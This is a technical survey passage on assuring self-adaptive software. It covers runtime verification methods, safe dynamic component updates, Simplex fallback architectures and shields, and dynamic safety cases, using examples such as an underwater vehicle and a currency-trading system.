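Measured values seldom repeat exactly, so the system has to round them, always in the safe direction. If the underwater vehicle measures a sensor's rate as 4.37 readings per second, it should round down to 4.3 to check throughput and up to 4.4 to check energy. Rounding to the nearest value could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

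The system can also use its idle time to check conditions that are likely to arise next. Suppose the vehicle records each sensor's rate in steps of 0.1, and the rates usually move by no more than one step at a time. The three sensors have 3³ − 1 = 26 neighbouring combinations of rates, which gives 3,822 cases across the 147 configurations. If each case takes 10 milliseconds, the vehicle can check them all in about 38 seconds. This is far too slow to do after a change, but it is practical to do beforehand if conditions stay steady for a minute.

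Checking only neighbouring cases in advance would miss a sudden sensor failure, which is the change that most needs a quick response. Engineers can add the failure of each sensor to the list of cases checked in advance. For changes not on that list, the system needs a method that works without a stored answer.

Engineers can also divide the whole range of parameter values into regions where the requirement always holds or always fails. At runtime, the system then only has to find which region contains its measurements. Filieri and colleagues note that the work generally grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and that storing many regions can also be a problem. Rectangular regions cannot fit every boundary exactly, so values closest to a boundary may remain undecided.

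### Estimating the answer from simulations

Statistical model checking generates random runs of the model and counts how many satisfy the property. It doesn't build the whole state space, so it needs little memory, and engineers can spread the runs over many processors. The result is an estimate with a margin of error *e* and a risk *d* that the true probability lies outside that margin. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs:

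*n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

An error of 0.01 and a risk of 0.05 require 18,445 runs, regardless of how many states the model has. Reducing the risk to 0.01 raises the number only to 26,492, but reducing the error to 0.001 instead raises it to about 1.84 million. If each run takes 0.1 milliseconds, checking a single configuration with 18,445 runs takes 1.8 seconds, nearly the vehicle's whole time budget.

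The risk also accumulates over configurations. If each of the vehicle's 147 estimates has a 5% risk of falling outside its margin, as many as seven could do so on average. Keeping the risk of even one such error to 5% takes about 43,400 runs per configuration.

An error of 0.01 is too large for the medical system, whose limit is 0.005. Distinguishing 0.0048 from 0.005 requires an error of at most 0.0002, for which the formula gives about 46 million runs. This is more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any probability, and estimates of small probabilities vary less from sample to sample. A calculation tailored to a probability near 0.0048 gives about 460,000 runs. Parametric model checking gets the exact answer for the same model with two multiplications.

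### Stopping early with a sequential test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test can save time over a fixed number of runs because it updates a running total after each run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose engineers want to know whether the probability of a failed alarm is at most 0.004 or at least 0.006, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each failure adds ln(0.006/0.004), or about 0.405, to the total, and each success subtracts about 0.002. The test accepts "at most 0.004" if the total falls to −2.94 and "at least 0.006" if it rises to 2.94.

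If no failure occurs, the sequential test stops after 1,465 runs. If the true failure probability is 0.02, it stops after about 500 on average. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 13,300 for the same risks of error. When the true probability is near the limit, the sequential test averages about 11,000 runs and sometimes takes longer than the fixed test. A system with a deadline therefore has to set a maximum number of runs and treat the result as undecided if the test reaches that maximum.

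The stated risks also do not apply between 0.004 and 0.006, where the test may give either answer. The medical system's actual probability, 0.0048, is in that range. Engineers could narrow the range to 0.0048–0.0052, but that takes about 25 times as many runs.

### Why rare failures are expensive to simulate

If a failure has a probability of one in a million, there is a 98% chance that the simulator will not produce it in 18,445 runs. The resulting estimate of zero is well within the margin of 0.01, but it does not show whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

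For rare events, engineers usually want to limit the relative error rather than the absolute error. An estimate within 10% of the true value at 95% confidence requires about 384 observed failures, because (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 384. At one failure per million runs, that takes about 384 million runs. A computer that completes 10,000 runs per second would need almost 11 hours.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulation runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Engineers simulate an altered model in which failures are common, then give each failure less weight to correct for the change. Poorly chosen alterations can make the estimate badly wrong, and alterations that worked well may no longer do so after the software adapts. Exact methods don't need importance sampling, because solving their equations takes about the same effort for a rare event as for a common one.

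Choices in the model are a further obstacle, because a simulator has to resolve each one and may not produce the worst case. For this reason, Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider ordinary simulation inappropriate for such models.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what engineers know before deployment and how much uncertainty they can accept in the answer.

| Situation | Suitable method | What could go wrong |
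|---|---|---|
| A few known probabilities change often, and the device is slow | Parametric | A probability outside the formula changes |
| Any probability may change, but usually only a few at a time | Incremental | A change affects most of the model |
| The structure changes in small ways | Incremental model construction | The analysis itself is still slow |
| Conditions recur or change gradually | Caching and looking ahead | A sudden change has no stored answer |
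| The model is too large to build, and an approximate answer is enough | Statistical | The failure is rare or close to the limit |

Engineers should first measure how long an ordinary model checker takes on the device that will run it, because a small model may need none of these methods. The alarm requirement is so simple that rebuilding its equations after every measurement would probably be fast enough. The other methods add code and tools that need their own assurance evidence.

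The underwater vehicle could use formulas for its 147 configurations because only the sensors' reading rates are expected to change. For a network with thousands of possible configurations, engineers could combine methods, using quick simulations to discard the worst configurations and then checking the most promising few exactly. This reserves the slower calculation for configurations near the limit, where statistical results are least reliable.

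Engineers should compare a method's slowest result, not its average, with the time budget. The two-process model that took 0.03 seconds in one version took 11.2 seconds in another, which would miss a 2-second deadline. A system with a deadline therefore also needs a fallback for late answers, like the vehicle's stopping rule.

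## Changing configuration safely and falling back when a check fails

Once a check has found a configuration that meets the requirements, the system still has to switch to it while in use. The switch can fail even if the old and new configurations are both correct.

In *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues describe a web system with four components. A portal gets a security token from an authentication component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the authentication component to verify the token and then starts working with a database. If the system replaces the authentication component with a version that uses stronger encryption after the old version has issued a token but before the token is verified, the new version rejects the valid token and the user's request fails. The authentication component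 is idle between those two steps, so waiting until a component is idle is not enough to make replacing it safe.

Baresi and colleagues define a correct update in terms of transactions, which are tasks that finish in bounded time and may involve several components. Transactions that end before the update must satisfy the old specification, and those that begin after it must satisfy the new one. A transaction that spans the update may satisfy either.

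One proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary update is correct, even if the component is idle and both versions work. In the proof, a component computes *g*(*g*(2)) and should get 0. The old *g* always returns 0. The new *g* returns 1 when given 2 and 0 when given 1, so the result is still 0. But if the system replaces *g* between the two calls, the new version receives the old version's 0. Given 0, it first runs some other program, so the update is correct only if that program eventually stops, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Engineers therefore rely on conditions that guarantee a correct update but also rule out some moments when updating would have been safe.

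### Quiescence

Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, proposed the best-known of these conditions, quiescence. To replace the authentication component, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It stops every component that could call the authentication component, directly or indirectly, from starting new transactions. Here these are the portal and the processing component.
2. It lets the transactions in progress finish. All the components, including the authentication component, keep serving them.
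3. When no transaction that might need the authentication component remains, that component is quiescent and the system replaces it.
4. The portal and the processing component resume.

The database component never calls the authentication component, so it can carry on as usual.

This is safe, but the change has to wait for the slowest transaction in progress, and new users have to wait until it is finished. Baresi and colleagues measured the effect on a travel-booking application whose requests normally took about 2.9 seconds. Updating one component by quiescence added up to 3 seconds to the requests it affected.

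The wait can also be much longer. In *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, Hayden, Saur and colleagues discuss a similar rule for programs with several threads, where an update waits until every thread has paused at a suitable point, and note that several researchers have warned this could delay an update indefinitely. Such delays matter more as updates become more frequent, a trend that *Change Is the Only Constant* (2022) links to modern development methods.

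### Tranquillity and version consistency

Vandewoude and colleagues proposed tranquillity as a less disruptive condition. The system may replace an idle component during a transaction if the transaction has not used the component yet or will not use it again. However, the condition covers only a transaction and the calls it makes directly, on the assumption that calls further down the chain are independent of the original transaction.

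The token example breaks that assumption. After issuing the token, the authentication component has finished its work for the portal and has not yet done any for the processing component. It therefore counts as tranquil at a moment when updating it is unsafe. In Baresi and colleagues' tests, tranquillity failed to guarantee a consistent update in about 5% to 10% of cases.

Under their own condition, version consistency, each transaction, including all the calls it leads to, must use only the old version of a component or only the new one. The table compares the three conditions for a single request.

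| Progress of the request | Quiescence | Tranquillity | Version consistency | Result of replacing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The portal has not yet asked for a token | Wait | Replace | Replace | The new version does both steps |
| The authentication component is issuing the token | Wait | Wait | Wait | The replacement interrupts its work |
| The token is issued but not verified | Wait | Replace | Wait | The new version rejects the token |
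| The token is verified and database work continues | Wait | Replace | Replace | The old version has done both steps |

To apply version consistency, components record which others each transaction has used and might still use. The system can then wait for a suitable moment to replace a component, block new transactions from using it, or run both versions side by side until the old one has no more work. For one heavily used component in the travel application, running both versions delayed requests by less than half a second, while blocking delayed them by up to 2 seconds. When the system waited instead, no suitable moment came within 30 seconds if requests arrived frequently.

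Keeping the records takes more management messages. Under the heaviest load, running both versions of that component took about 746, compared with 12 for quiescence. For another component that many others depended on, blocking caused 20% to 30% more disruption on average than quiescence did. Blocking can also cause a deadlock if a blocked transaction holds a resource that another one needs.

Version consistency also assumes that the connections between components stay the same. It would cover replacing the medical-assistance system's alarm supplier with a compatible one, but not adding a service that informs relatives.

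### Specifying the passage between two behaviours

Zhang and Cheng specify an adaptation by writing one formula for the old behaviour and one for the new, then stating how the system passes between them. They add an operator, written here as ⇀, to linear temporal logic. A run satisfies φ ⇀ ψ if it can be cut in two so that the first part satisfies φ and the rest satisfies ψ. Engineers can also set a condition on the two states on either side of the cut.

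With this operator, Zhang and Cheng define three kinds of adaptation:

- **One-point adaptation.** After a request to adapt, the old behaviour continues until it has met all its obligations, and then the new behaviour begins. The formula is (old ∧ F request) ⇀ new.
- **Guided adaptation.** After the request, a restriction on the old behaviour brings it to a point where it has met its obligations. The formula is (old ∧ (F request ⇀ restriction)) ⇀ new.
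- **Overlap adaptation.** The new behaviour begins before the old one ends, and a restriction applies while both are active.

Baresi and colleagues' three strategies fit these definitions closely. Waiting is one-point adaptation, blocking is guided adaptation, and running both versions is overlap adaptation. One-point adaptation is the simplest, but it works only if the old behaviour is certain to reach a suitable point. The busy component in the travel application did not reach one within 30 seconds. Quiescence is a form of guided adaptation because it restricts which transactions can start.

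Overlap suits systems that cannot pause. Zhang and Cheng's example is a program that encrypts live audio and switches to a stronger cipher. After the request to switch, the old filter accepts no more packets, and the new filter sends nothing until the old one has sent everything it accepted. The listener hears no long interruption, and the receiver does not have to separate packets from the two filters.

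Zhang and Cheng prove that all three kinds of adaptation preserve some properties that the old and new behaviours share. If neither behaviour ever sends an unencrypted packet, neither does the adapting system. If both eventually send every packet they receive, so does the adapting system, because the old behaviour meets its obligations before it ends. In the token failure, the system breaks that rule by switching while a verification is still due. These results do not cover every temporal property, so engineers have to check more complicated ones separately.

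Some systems cannot wait for a change to finish. *An Empirical Comparison of Formalisms for Modelling and Analysis of Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2016) warns that delaying a time-critical service past its deadline can make the environment irrecoverably unstable. For large real-time systems, the paper considers it best to reconfigure while the application keeps running, provided that engineers can control interference between the application and the reconfiguration. It describes this approach as the least researched.

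### The Simplex architecture

If a check fails or a new configuration behaves badly, the system needs a trustworthy fallback. The underwater vehicle sets its speed to zero. The Simplex architecture generalises this idea by pairing a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module lets the complex controller run while that is safe and otherwise hands control to the simple one. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

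The decision module only has to keep the system in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe. It does not have to check whether the complex controller's commands are good. Because the module checks at intervals, it must switch to the simple controller if the complex controller could take the system out of this region by the next check.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a reaction time of half a second, during which the speed stays constant. For speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the car needs a stopping distance of

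*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The car is therefore in the recoverable region if the obstacle is more than 50 metres away. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car could have travelled 2.01 metres and reached 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 50.9 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch now if the gap is less than about 52.9 metres.

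Such regions are harder to find for most systems. Yang, Islam and colleagues find them with barrier certificates in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. These certificates are proofs similar to those of Lyapunov's method. Each identifies a boundary around the unsafe states that the system cannot cross while the simple controller is in control.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways to turn such a region into a switching rule. Engineers can calculate an algebraic rule in advance. This rule takes very little computation at runtime, but it switches too readily if the certificate covers only part of the true region. Other designs do more of the proof at runtime. When a prediction leaves the known region, they calculate whether the simple controller could still recover. Some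 check whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time.

### Correcting single actions

Simplex temporarily replaces the controller, whereas runtime enforcement leaves the original software in charge and corrects, delays or blocks individual actions. In the currency-trading system, an enforcer could hold back any order until the system has verified its current configuration. This needs no model of the environment, because the enforcer can observe every verification and controls every order.

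A monitor only has to detect a violation, but an enforcer has to act before one occurs and needs a permitted alternative to each action it blocks. For example, blocking orders can guarantee that a system places none too early, but it cannot guarantee that the system eventually places one.

When safety depends on what happens after an action, the enforcer needs to look ahead. A shield is an enforcer that engineers compute from a safety property and a model of how the environment can respond. The algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the property. It then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set. Once the algorithm has no more states to remove, the shield permits only actions certain to keep the system inside that set.

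For example, a vehicle might move along a track divided into cells. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or leave it unchanged, up to a maximum of two cells per step, and it then moves at the new speed. If it is travelling at speed 2 with no free cells ahead, it can slow only to speed 1 and must hit the obstacle, so the algorithm removes that state. If it is travelling at speed 1 with two free cells ahead, accelerating would bring it to the last free cell at speed 2, which is the removed state. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration one step before a collision becomes unavoidable, and can keep the speed at 1 instead.

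This guarantee assumes that the brakes always reduce the speed by one. If the track is icy and they do not, the shield may permit an action that ends in a collision.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for physical systems with machine-learned components, recommends supplementing assurance before deployment with runtime enforcement and verified safety envelopes, because realistic systems of this kind cannot yet be completely verified. It bases its runtime protection on Simplex, with a shield or a switch to intervene.

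### What fallback costs

A cautious switching rule interrupts the complex controller when there is no danger. To be safe on a slippery road, where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the rule must allow a stopping distance of 90 metres instead of 50. On a dry road, the simple controller would then take over about 40 metres earlier than necessary. If this happens often, the system gets little benefit from the complex controller.

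Control can also switch back and forth rapidly near the boundary, which is called chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* lists chattering as a drawback of filters that correct unsafe commands, but a Simplex system can also chatter if it returns control too soon. Engineers can reduce this with separate thresholds, for example by switching to the simple controller at 53 metres and returning control only above 70 metres. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

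The rule can also switch too late, because physical changes can invalidate the recoverable region. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that the original design may not work after a physical failure changes how the system responds. If the car's module assumes a dry road when the road is slippery, and lets the car get within 60 metres of the obstacle, the car hits it at about 12 metres per second even if it starts its braking procedure at once.

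Self-adaptive software can cause such a change itself. To save energy, for example, the adaptation logic might switch off a sensor that the simple controller needs. Engineers therefore have to either prevent the adaptation logic from changing anything the fallback relies on, or have it check before each change that the fallback will still work.

Many systems have no safe resting state. An aeroplane has to keep flying, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause another accident. The fallback then has to keep the system operating until it reaches safety, which makes the fallback more complicated and harder to verify. It also has to be ready in time. If the car's simple controller needs an extra second to start, the required distance rises by 20 metres, to 70.

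Finally, one fault can affect both controllers. Suppose they share a distance sensor with the decision module, and the sensor reads 10 metres too high. When the module switches at a reading of 52.9 metres, the obstacle is only 42.9 metres away. The car hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second, even though every program has followed its specification.

*Synergistic Simplex* notes that running several copies or implementations of a program leaves a system vulnerable to shared faults and design errors, which are common in machine-learned components. It recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and applies this to vehicle perception. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that separating the two controllers in the design does not show that they are independent enough. The safety case must examine what they share,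 including sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. It must also show that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system in its safe set.

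## Building an assurance case that is updated as the system changes

When self-adaptive software switches configuration, some of the evidence in its assurance case describes a configuration that is no longer running. A person or program then has to find the claims that relied on that evidence and support them again.

New defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need a safety case (an assurance case about safety) before they can be certified and approved, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. Keeping one current by hand is laborious. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change makes others necessary across requirements, evidence and design information. Engineers have to trace these changes through poorly structured documents, and the standards that require the revisions contain little guidance on how to make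 them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Industry widely uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw assurance arguments as diagrams. This table illustrates GSN's main elements using the earlier argument about a heating system's software. The last two examples are invented.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The software is always safe |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue about each function separately |
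| Solution | An item of evidence | Simulation results for the control function |
| Context | What a claim or strategy applies to | The list of functions: control and monitoring |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on but does not support | The thermostat reports the correct temperature |
| Justification | A reason for a step in the argument | The functions run on separate processors |

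One kind of arrow connects a goal to its support, and another connects it to its context. If the simulation results become invalid, an engineer can follow the arrows from that evidence to the claim about the control function and then to the top claim. The claim about the monitoring function needs no new evidence. However, the engineer can trace only the dependencies that somebody has drawn, and the diagram can still contain bad reasoning. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* warns that large, complex arguments can look plausible and still have flaws.

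Engineers can also leave parts of a diagram unfinished. They mark an element "uninstantiated" if it contains a placeholder, such as {System X}, and "undeveloped" if it still needs support. A reusable argument with such gaps is called a pattern. An "away goal" refers to a claim that engineers argue for in a separate module.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety case to the system in operation. In his slides based on that paper, titled *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli describes the aim as continuously computing confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and updating the reasoning about it before harm occurs. He cites the inquiry into the RAF Nimrod accident, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

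The method is a cycle of four steps:

1. **Identify.** Engineers list the sources of uncertainty in the case, called assurance deficits, and link each to variables they can measure.
2. **Monitor.** They collect data on those variables from operations, maintenance and incident reports.
3. **Analyse.** They check the data against thresholds and update their confidence in the related claims.
4. **Respond.** They change the system, the case or both, following rules prepared in advance where possible.

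Habli gives two examples of such rules. The first applies when part of an argument depends on air traffic staying below a certain density, and it removes that part if traffic exceeds the limit. The second creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. The first rule leaves a claim with less support, so engineers also need to decide what the system does until they restore that support. Habli leaves open how to choose the most important deficits and whether restructuring an argument needs a new theory.

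### The seven stages of ENTRUST

ENTRUST applies this idea to self-adaptive software. Engineers carry out the first five stages, and the system repeats the last two whenever it reconfigures:

1. **Develop the models.** Engineers model the adaptation logic, the managed system and its environment, leaving quantities they cannot know yet as parameters.
2. **Verify the adaptation logic.** They check that it satisfies properties every such system needs, such as freedom from deadlock, and that it always meets the fail-safe requirement.
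3. **Fill in part of the argument.** They take a GSN pattern for self-adaptive software and add the evidence available so far.
4. **Assemble the adaptation logic.** They connect the verified models to the virtual machine that runs them, to a probabilistic model checker, and to the managed system.
5. **Deploy the system.** They install it and choose a starting configuration, preferably the fail-safe one.
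6. **Adapt.** The running system measures the unknown quantities, checks the possible configurations, selects one and keeps the verification results.
7. **Complete the argument.** It fills the remaining placeholders with the new configuration and results, then stores this version of the argument.

The top goal in the pattern is that the system satisfies its requirements. One claim below it is that the current configuration satisfies them, and another is that the adaptation logic can restore compliance by reconfiguring if conditions change. The first claim branches into a goal for each requirement. Each of these goals needs a verification result and an away goal that the managed system implements the configuration the model checker verified. Another away goal covers errors that the adaptation logic or the engineering process might introduce.

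For the underwater vehicle, the evidence that engineers can supply at design time consists of the tests of the virtual machine, the record of successful use of the model checkers, the proofs about the adaptation logic, and the proof of R4, the stopping rule. The identity of the current configuration and the results for R1 (throughput), R2 (energy) and R3 (cost) are left as placeholders to be filled at runtime. Because the R4 evidence is available from design time, Calinescu and colleagues can offer a minimal assurance case for the stationary vehicle even when the model checker finds no configuration that satisfies R1, R2 and R3.

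### The underwater vehicle's updated case

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking 4 readings per second. It takes about 29 readings per 10 metres. Sensor 3 then slows to 1 reading per second, and the total falls to at most

(4 + 1) × 10/2.8 ≈ 18

The configuration now violates R1, which requires 20 accurate readings, because it produces fewer than 20 readings. Calinescu and colleagues calculated that only 13 of them would be accurate.

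The analyse step checks all 147 configurations at the new rate and discards those that violate R1 or R2. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of energy and travel time, with weights of 1 and 200. The configuration with the lowest sum uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. These sensors take about 28 readings per 10 metres, and the model predicts that 21 of them will be accurate. They use about 77 joules, excluding the energy for switching, well below the limit of 120.

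The speed is close to the fastest that R1 allows. If accuracy falls with speed as in the simulator's formula, the next speed on the list, 3.4 metres per second, would give only about 19 accurate readings.

The vehicle switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, then changes speed. The assurance case changes as follows:

| Part of the case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Context: current configuration | Sensors 2 and 3, 2.8 m/s | Sensors 1 and 2, 3.2 m/s |
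| Claim about R1 | The old configuration achieves R1 | The new configuration achieves R1 |
| Evidence for R1 | A result for the old configuration and rates | 21 accurate readings per 10 metres |
| Claims and evidence for R2 and R3 | Results for the old configuration and rates | Results for the new configuration and rates |
| Evidence for R4 | Proof covering every configuration | The same proof |
| Evidence for the virtual machine and adaptation logic | Tests and proofs from design time | The same tests and proofs |

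If R1 had required more than 50 accurate readings, no configuration could have met both R1 and R2. The vehicle would then have stopped and recorded the results that ruled out the alternatives, so an auditor could later see why.

### How well ENTRUST worked

Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on the simulated vehicle and on a prototype of the currency-trading system. In one mission lasting 2,100 simulated seconds, they made the vehicle's sensors slow down and recover. With its starting configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 accurate readings per 10 metres during the three slowdowns. It instead changed its sensors and speed each time. In further experiments with three to six sensors, the vehicle found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped.

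The trading-system experiment varied the suppliers' reliability and response times. When the probability that a market-data supplier would succeed fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the system replaced it with a more reliable supplier. This allowed the system to also use a faster but slightly less reliable supplier for economic analysis and still meet the reliability requirement. One measured change can therefore alter several parts of the configuration, and the updated case has to cover all of them. After a later change, the evidence in the argument was a predicted success probability of 0.926, against a requirement of 0.9.

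Checking the adaptation logic before deployment took less than 12 minutes per property. At runtime, checking all the configurations on a laptop took less than 1.5 seconds of processor time for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. Both systems must find a configuration within 2 seconds, so the trading system may have little time to spare.

Checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or suppliers, and Calinescu and colleagues consider this version practical for up to hundreds of configurations. With five suppliers for each of its six services, the trading system would have 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations. At 30 milliseconds each, checking them all would take nearly 8 minutes, though faster model checking would reduce this. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem in groups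 of cooperating vehicles or robots, which can combine their services in too many ways for engineers to assure every combination in advance. It specifies modular safety cases before deployment to support safety assessment at runtime.

The experiments are good evidence that ENTRUST chose suitable configurations under the changes it faced. The evidence that its assurance cases are valid is weaker, because the research team judged them itself, using guidance from safety standards, and no regulator reviewed them. Calinescu and colleagues say that ENTRUST had not yet been through the real-world trials needed to produce the evidence a regulator would expect.

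The cases also depend on the earlier assumptions that the managed system works correctly and has the right requirements. The GSN diagram shows some of these assumptions as away goals or undeveloped goals, so a reviewer can see which other arguments the case needs. The software does not supply those arguments.

### Challenging the argument itself

Filling a template replaces old evidence with new evidence but doesn't test whether the evidence is enough for the claim. In the vehicle's case, R1 requires at least 20 accurate readings for every 10 metres, but the model checker evaluates a formula about the expected number, which an average of 21 satisfies. Even if the sensors take exactly 28 readings over each 10-metre stretch, each accurate with probability 0.75, about a quarter of stretches will by chance have fewer than 20 accurate readings. If the mission needs 20 every time, the claim is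 wrong, and recalculating the average after each reconfiguration will not reveal this.

There is still good reason to keep the argument's structure fixed. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, summarise the traditional view that engineers should not update an argument frequently, and that an argument which needs updating after operation begins was invalid from the start. A fixed pattern also lets people review the reasoning before the software uses it, which they could not do if the software rewrote it every few seconds. The review has to include a serious attempt to find faults.

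Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) limits arguments to five kinds of building block, with strict rules for using them, and aims for steps in which the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Engineers then search systematically for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The finished case records the defeaters and the answers to them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tries the method on AI systems, describes the standard as met when no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to deploy.

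One defeater for the vehicle's assurance case is that an average of 21 does not guarantee 20 every time. Engineers could answer it by showing that the mission needs only an average, or by changing the formula to limit the probability of a shortfall. Another defeater is that murky water might make readings less accurate without changing the sensors' rates. The monitor in ENTRUST tracks the rates, so this change would not trigger a new analysis. Engineers would have to add a measure of accuracy or restrict the claim to clear water.

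*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends building counter-cases, which argue against the original claims, to reduce confirmation bias, but engineers can still answer only the defeaters that somebody thinks of. Assurance 2.0 also includes a method for calculating numerical confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that the absolute numbers for higher-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparisons. A rule that stops the vehicle when confidence in its top claim drops below 0.95 would therefore need a separate reason for choosing 0.95.

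### Safety performance indicators

Defeaters identified before launch can be monitored afterwards. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for safety performance indicators, each of which ties a claim in the safety case to a measured quantity and a threshold. If the measurement breaches the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to reconsider it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that lagging indicators count past harm or failures, while leading indicators give earlier warning. For the underwater vehicle, a lagging indicator might be the number of missions that return unusable data. A leading indicator might be how often two sensors disagree about the same water, which could reveal the effect of murky water even while the sensors' rates stay normal.

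The threshold for a safety indicator needs to be chosen carefully. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) considers a self-taxiing aircraft that may leave the side of the runway at most once per million taxi operations. The paper turns this limit into an indicator that is breached if more than one such event occurs in a million operations. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and events are independent, the aircraft still has about a 26% chance of breaching the indicator. If the true rate is three times the limit, it has about a 20% chance of passing. A single pass or breach is therefore weak evidence about the underlying risk, which is a reason to measure more frequent precursors as well.

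Denney and Pai are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. An airport might let the aircraft stray farther from the centreline in good weather, to clear the runway sooner. If no accident follows, the change looks harmless even though the safety margin has shrunk. They add that earlier dynamic safety cases could identify claims that might no longer hold, but did not make the change in risk explicit. They therefore connect indicators both to the argument and to a model of how events lead to accidents.

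### What people can endorse

ENTRUST stores a version of the case for every reconfiguration, partly so that human operators can endorse major changes. Calinescu and colleagues note that some regulations may require supervision. UK rules at the time allowed unmanned aircraft of up to 20 kilograms to adapt certain functions themselves, including collision avoidance, if the aircraft stayed within the operator's sight.

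Human endorsement suits slow, important changes, such as approving a new supplier for the trading system. It cannot protect the underwater vehicle from a sudden sensor failure, because the vehicle must respond within 2 seconds and usually has no contact with its operators. Endorsement also has limited value if operators see only a completed template. To challenge the argument, they need to see the unresolved defeaters and the indicators close to their thresholds.

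### Tools and trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent tools link the argument more closely to its evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a plugin that regenerates parts of a GSN argument whenever the properties or results from the model checker PRISM change. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one.

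Besides filling placeholders, the wider framework would mark a goal as reopened if a monitor detected a broken assumption or confidence in the goal fell below its threshold. After a change to the system, it would classify goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to replace first. Software would handle low-impact claims, and people would review the important ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part so far, so their work on the robot provides no evidence of how well reopening goals works in operation.

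Another tool, nLoop, connects claims to evidence from development and operation. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* explains that safety performance indicators determine whether each claim is still valid, and that developers can use an invalid claim as a signal to update the system.

*CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitors for typically reporting only that a constraint is or is not violated, without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure. Herd and colleagues offer one way to quantify confidence in a claim. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that count against it, the three values are

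belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

In their example, a program that detects traffic cones found 2,334 and missed 106 in tests. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. (They then add some uncertainty, because the test data may be imperfect.)

If engineers added runtime observations to these counts, the large test set would hide new problems. For example, 10 violations in 50 observations would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.953. Herd and colleagues instead move belief directly to disbelief when the indicator detects violations, and raise confidence gradually when it does not. The case then responds faster, but the result is no longer an ordinary Bayesian estimate, so engineers should be careful about reading it as the probability that the claim is true. They demonstrated the method in a driving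 simulator.

Researchers have also begun to adapt dynamic safety cases to particular industries. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, published in December 2025, proposes reusable argument patterns and indicators for collaborative robots, whose safety features include limits on force and speed. It describes practical applications of such cases as still scarce.

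## Assuring adaptation logic that uses machine learning

Analysing every configuration takes longer as the adaptation space grows, so researchers use machine learning to speed up the adaptation logic's decisions. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a literature review, lists six uses of learning, including changing adaptation rules, keeping runtime models up to date and reducing large adaptation spaces. How much a learner weakens the assurance depends on how the system uses the learner's output.

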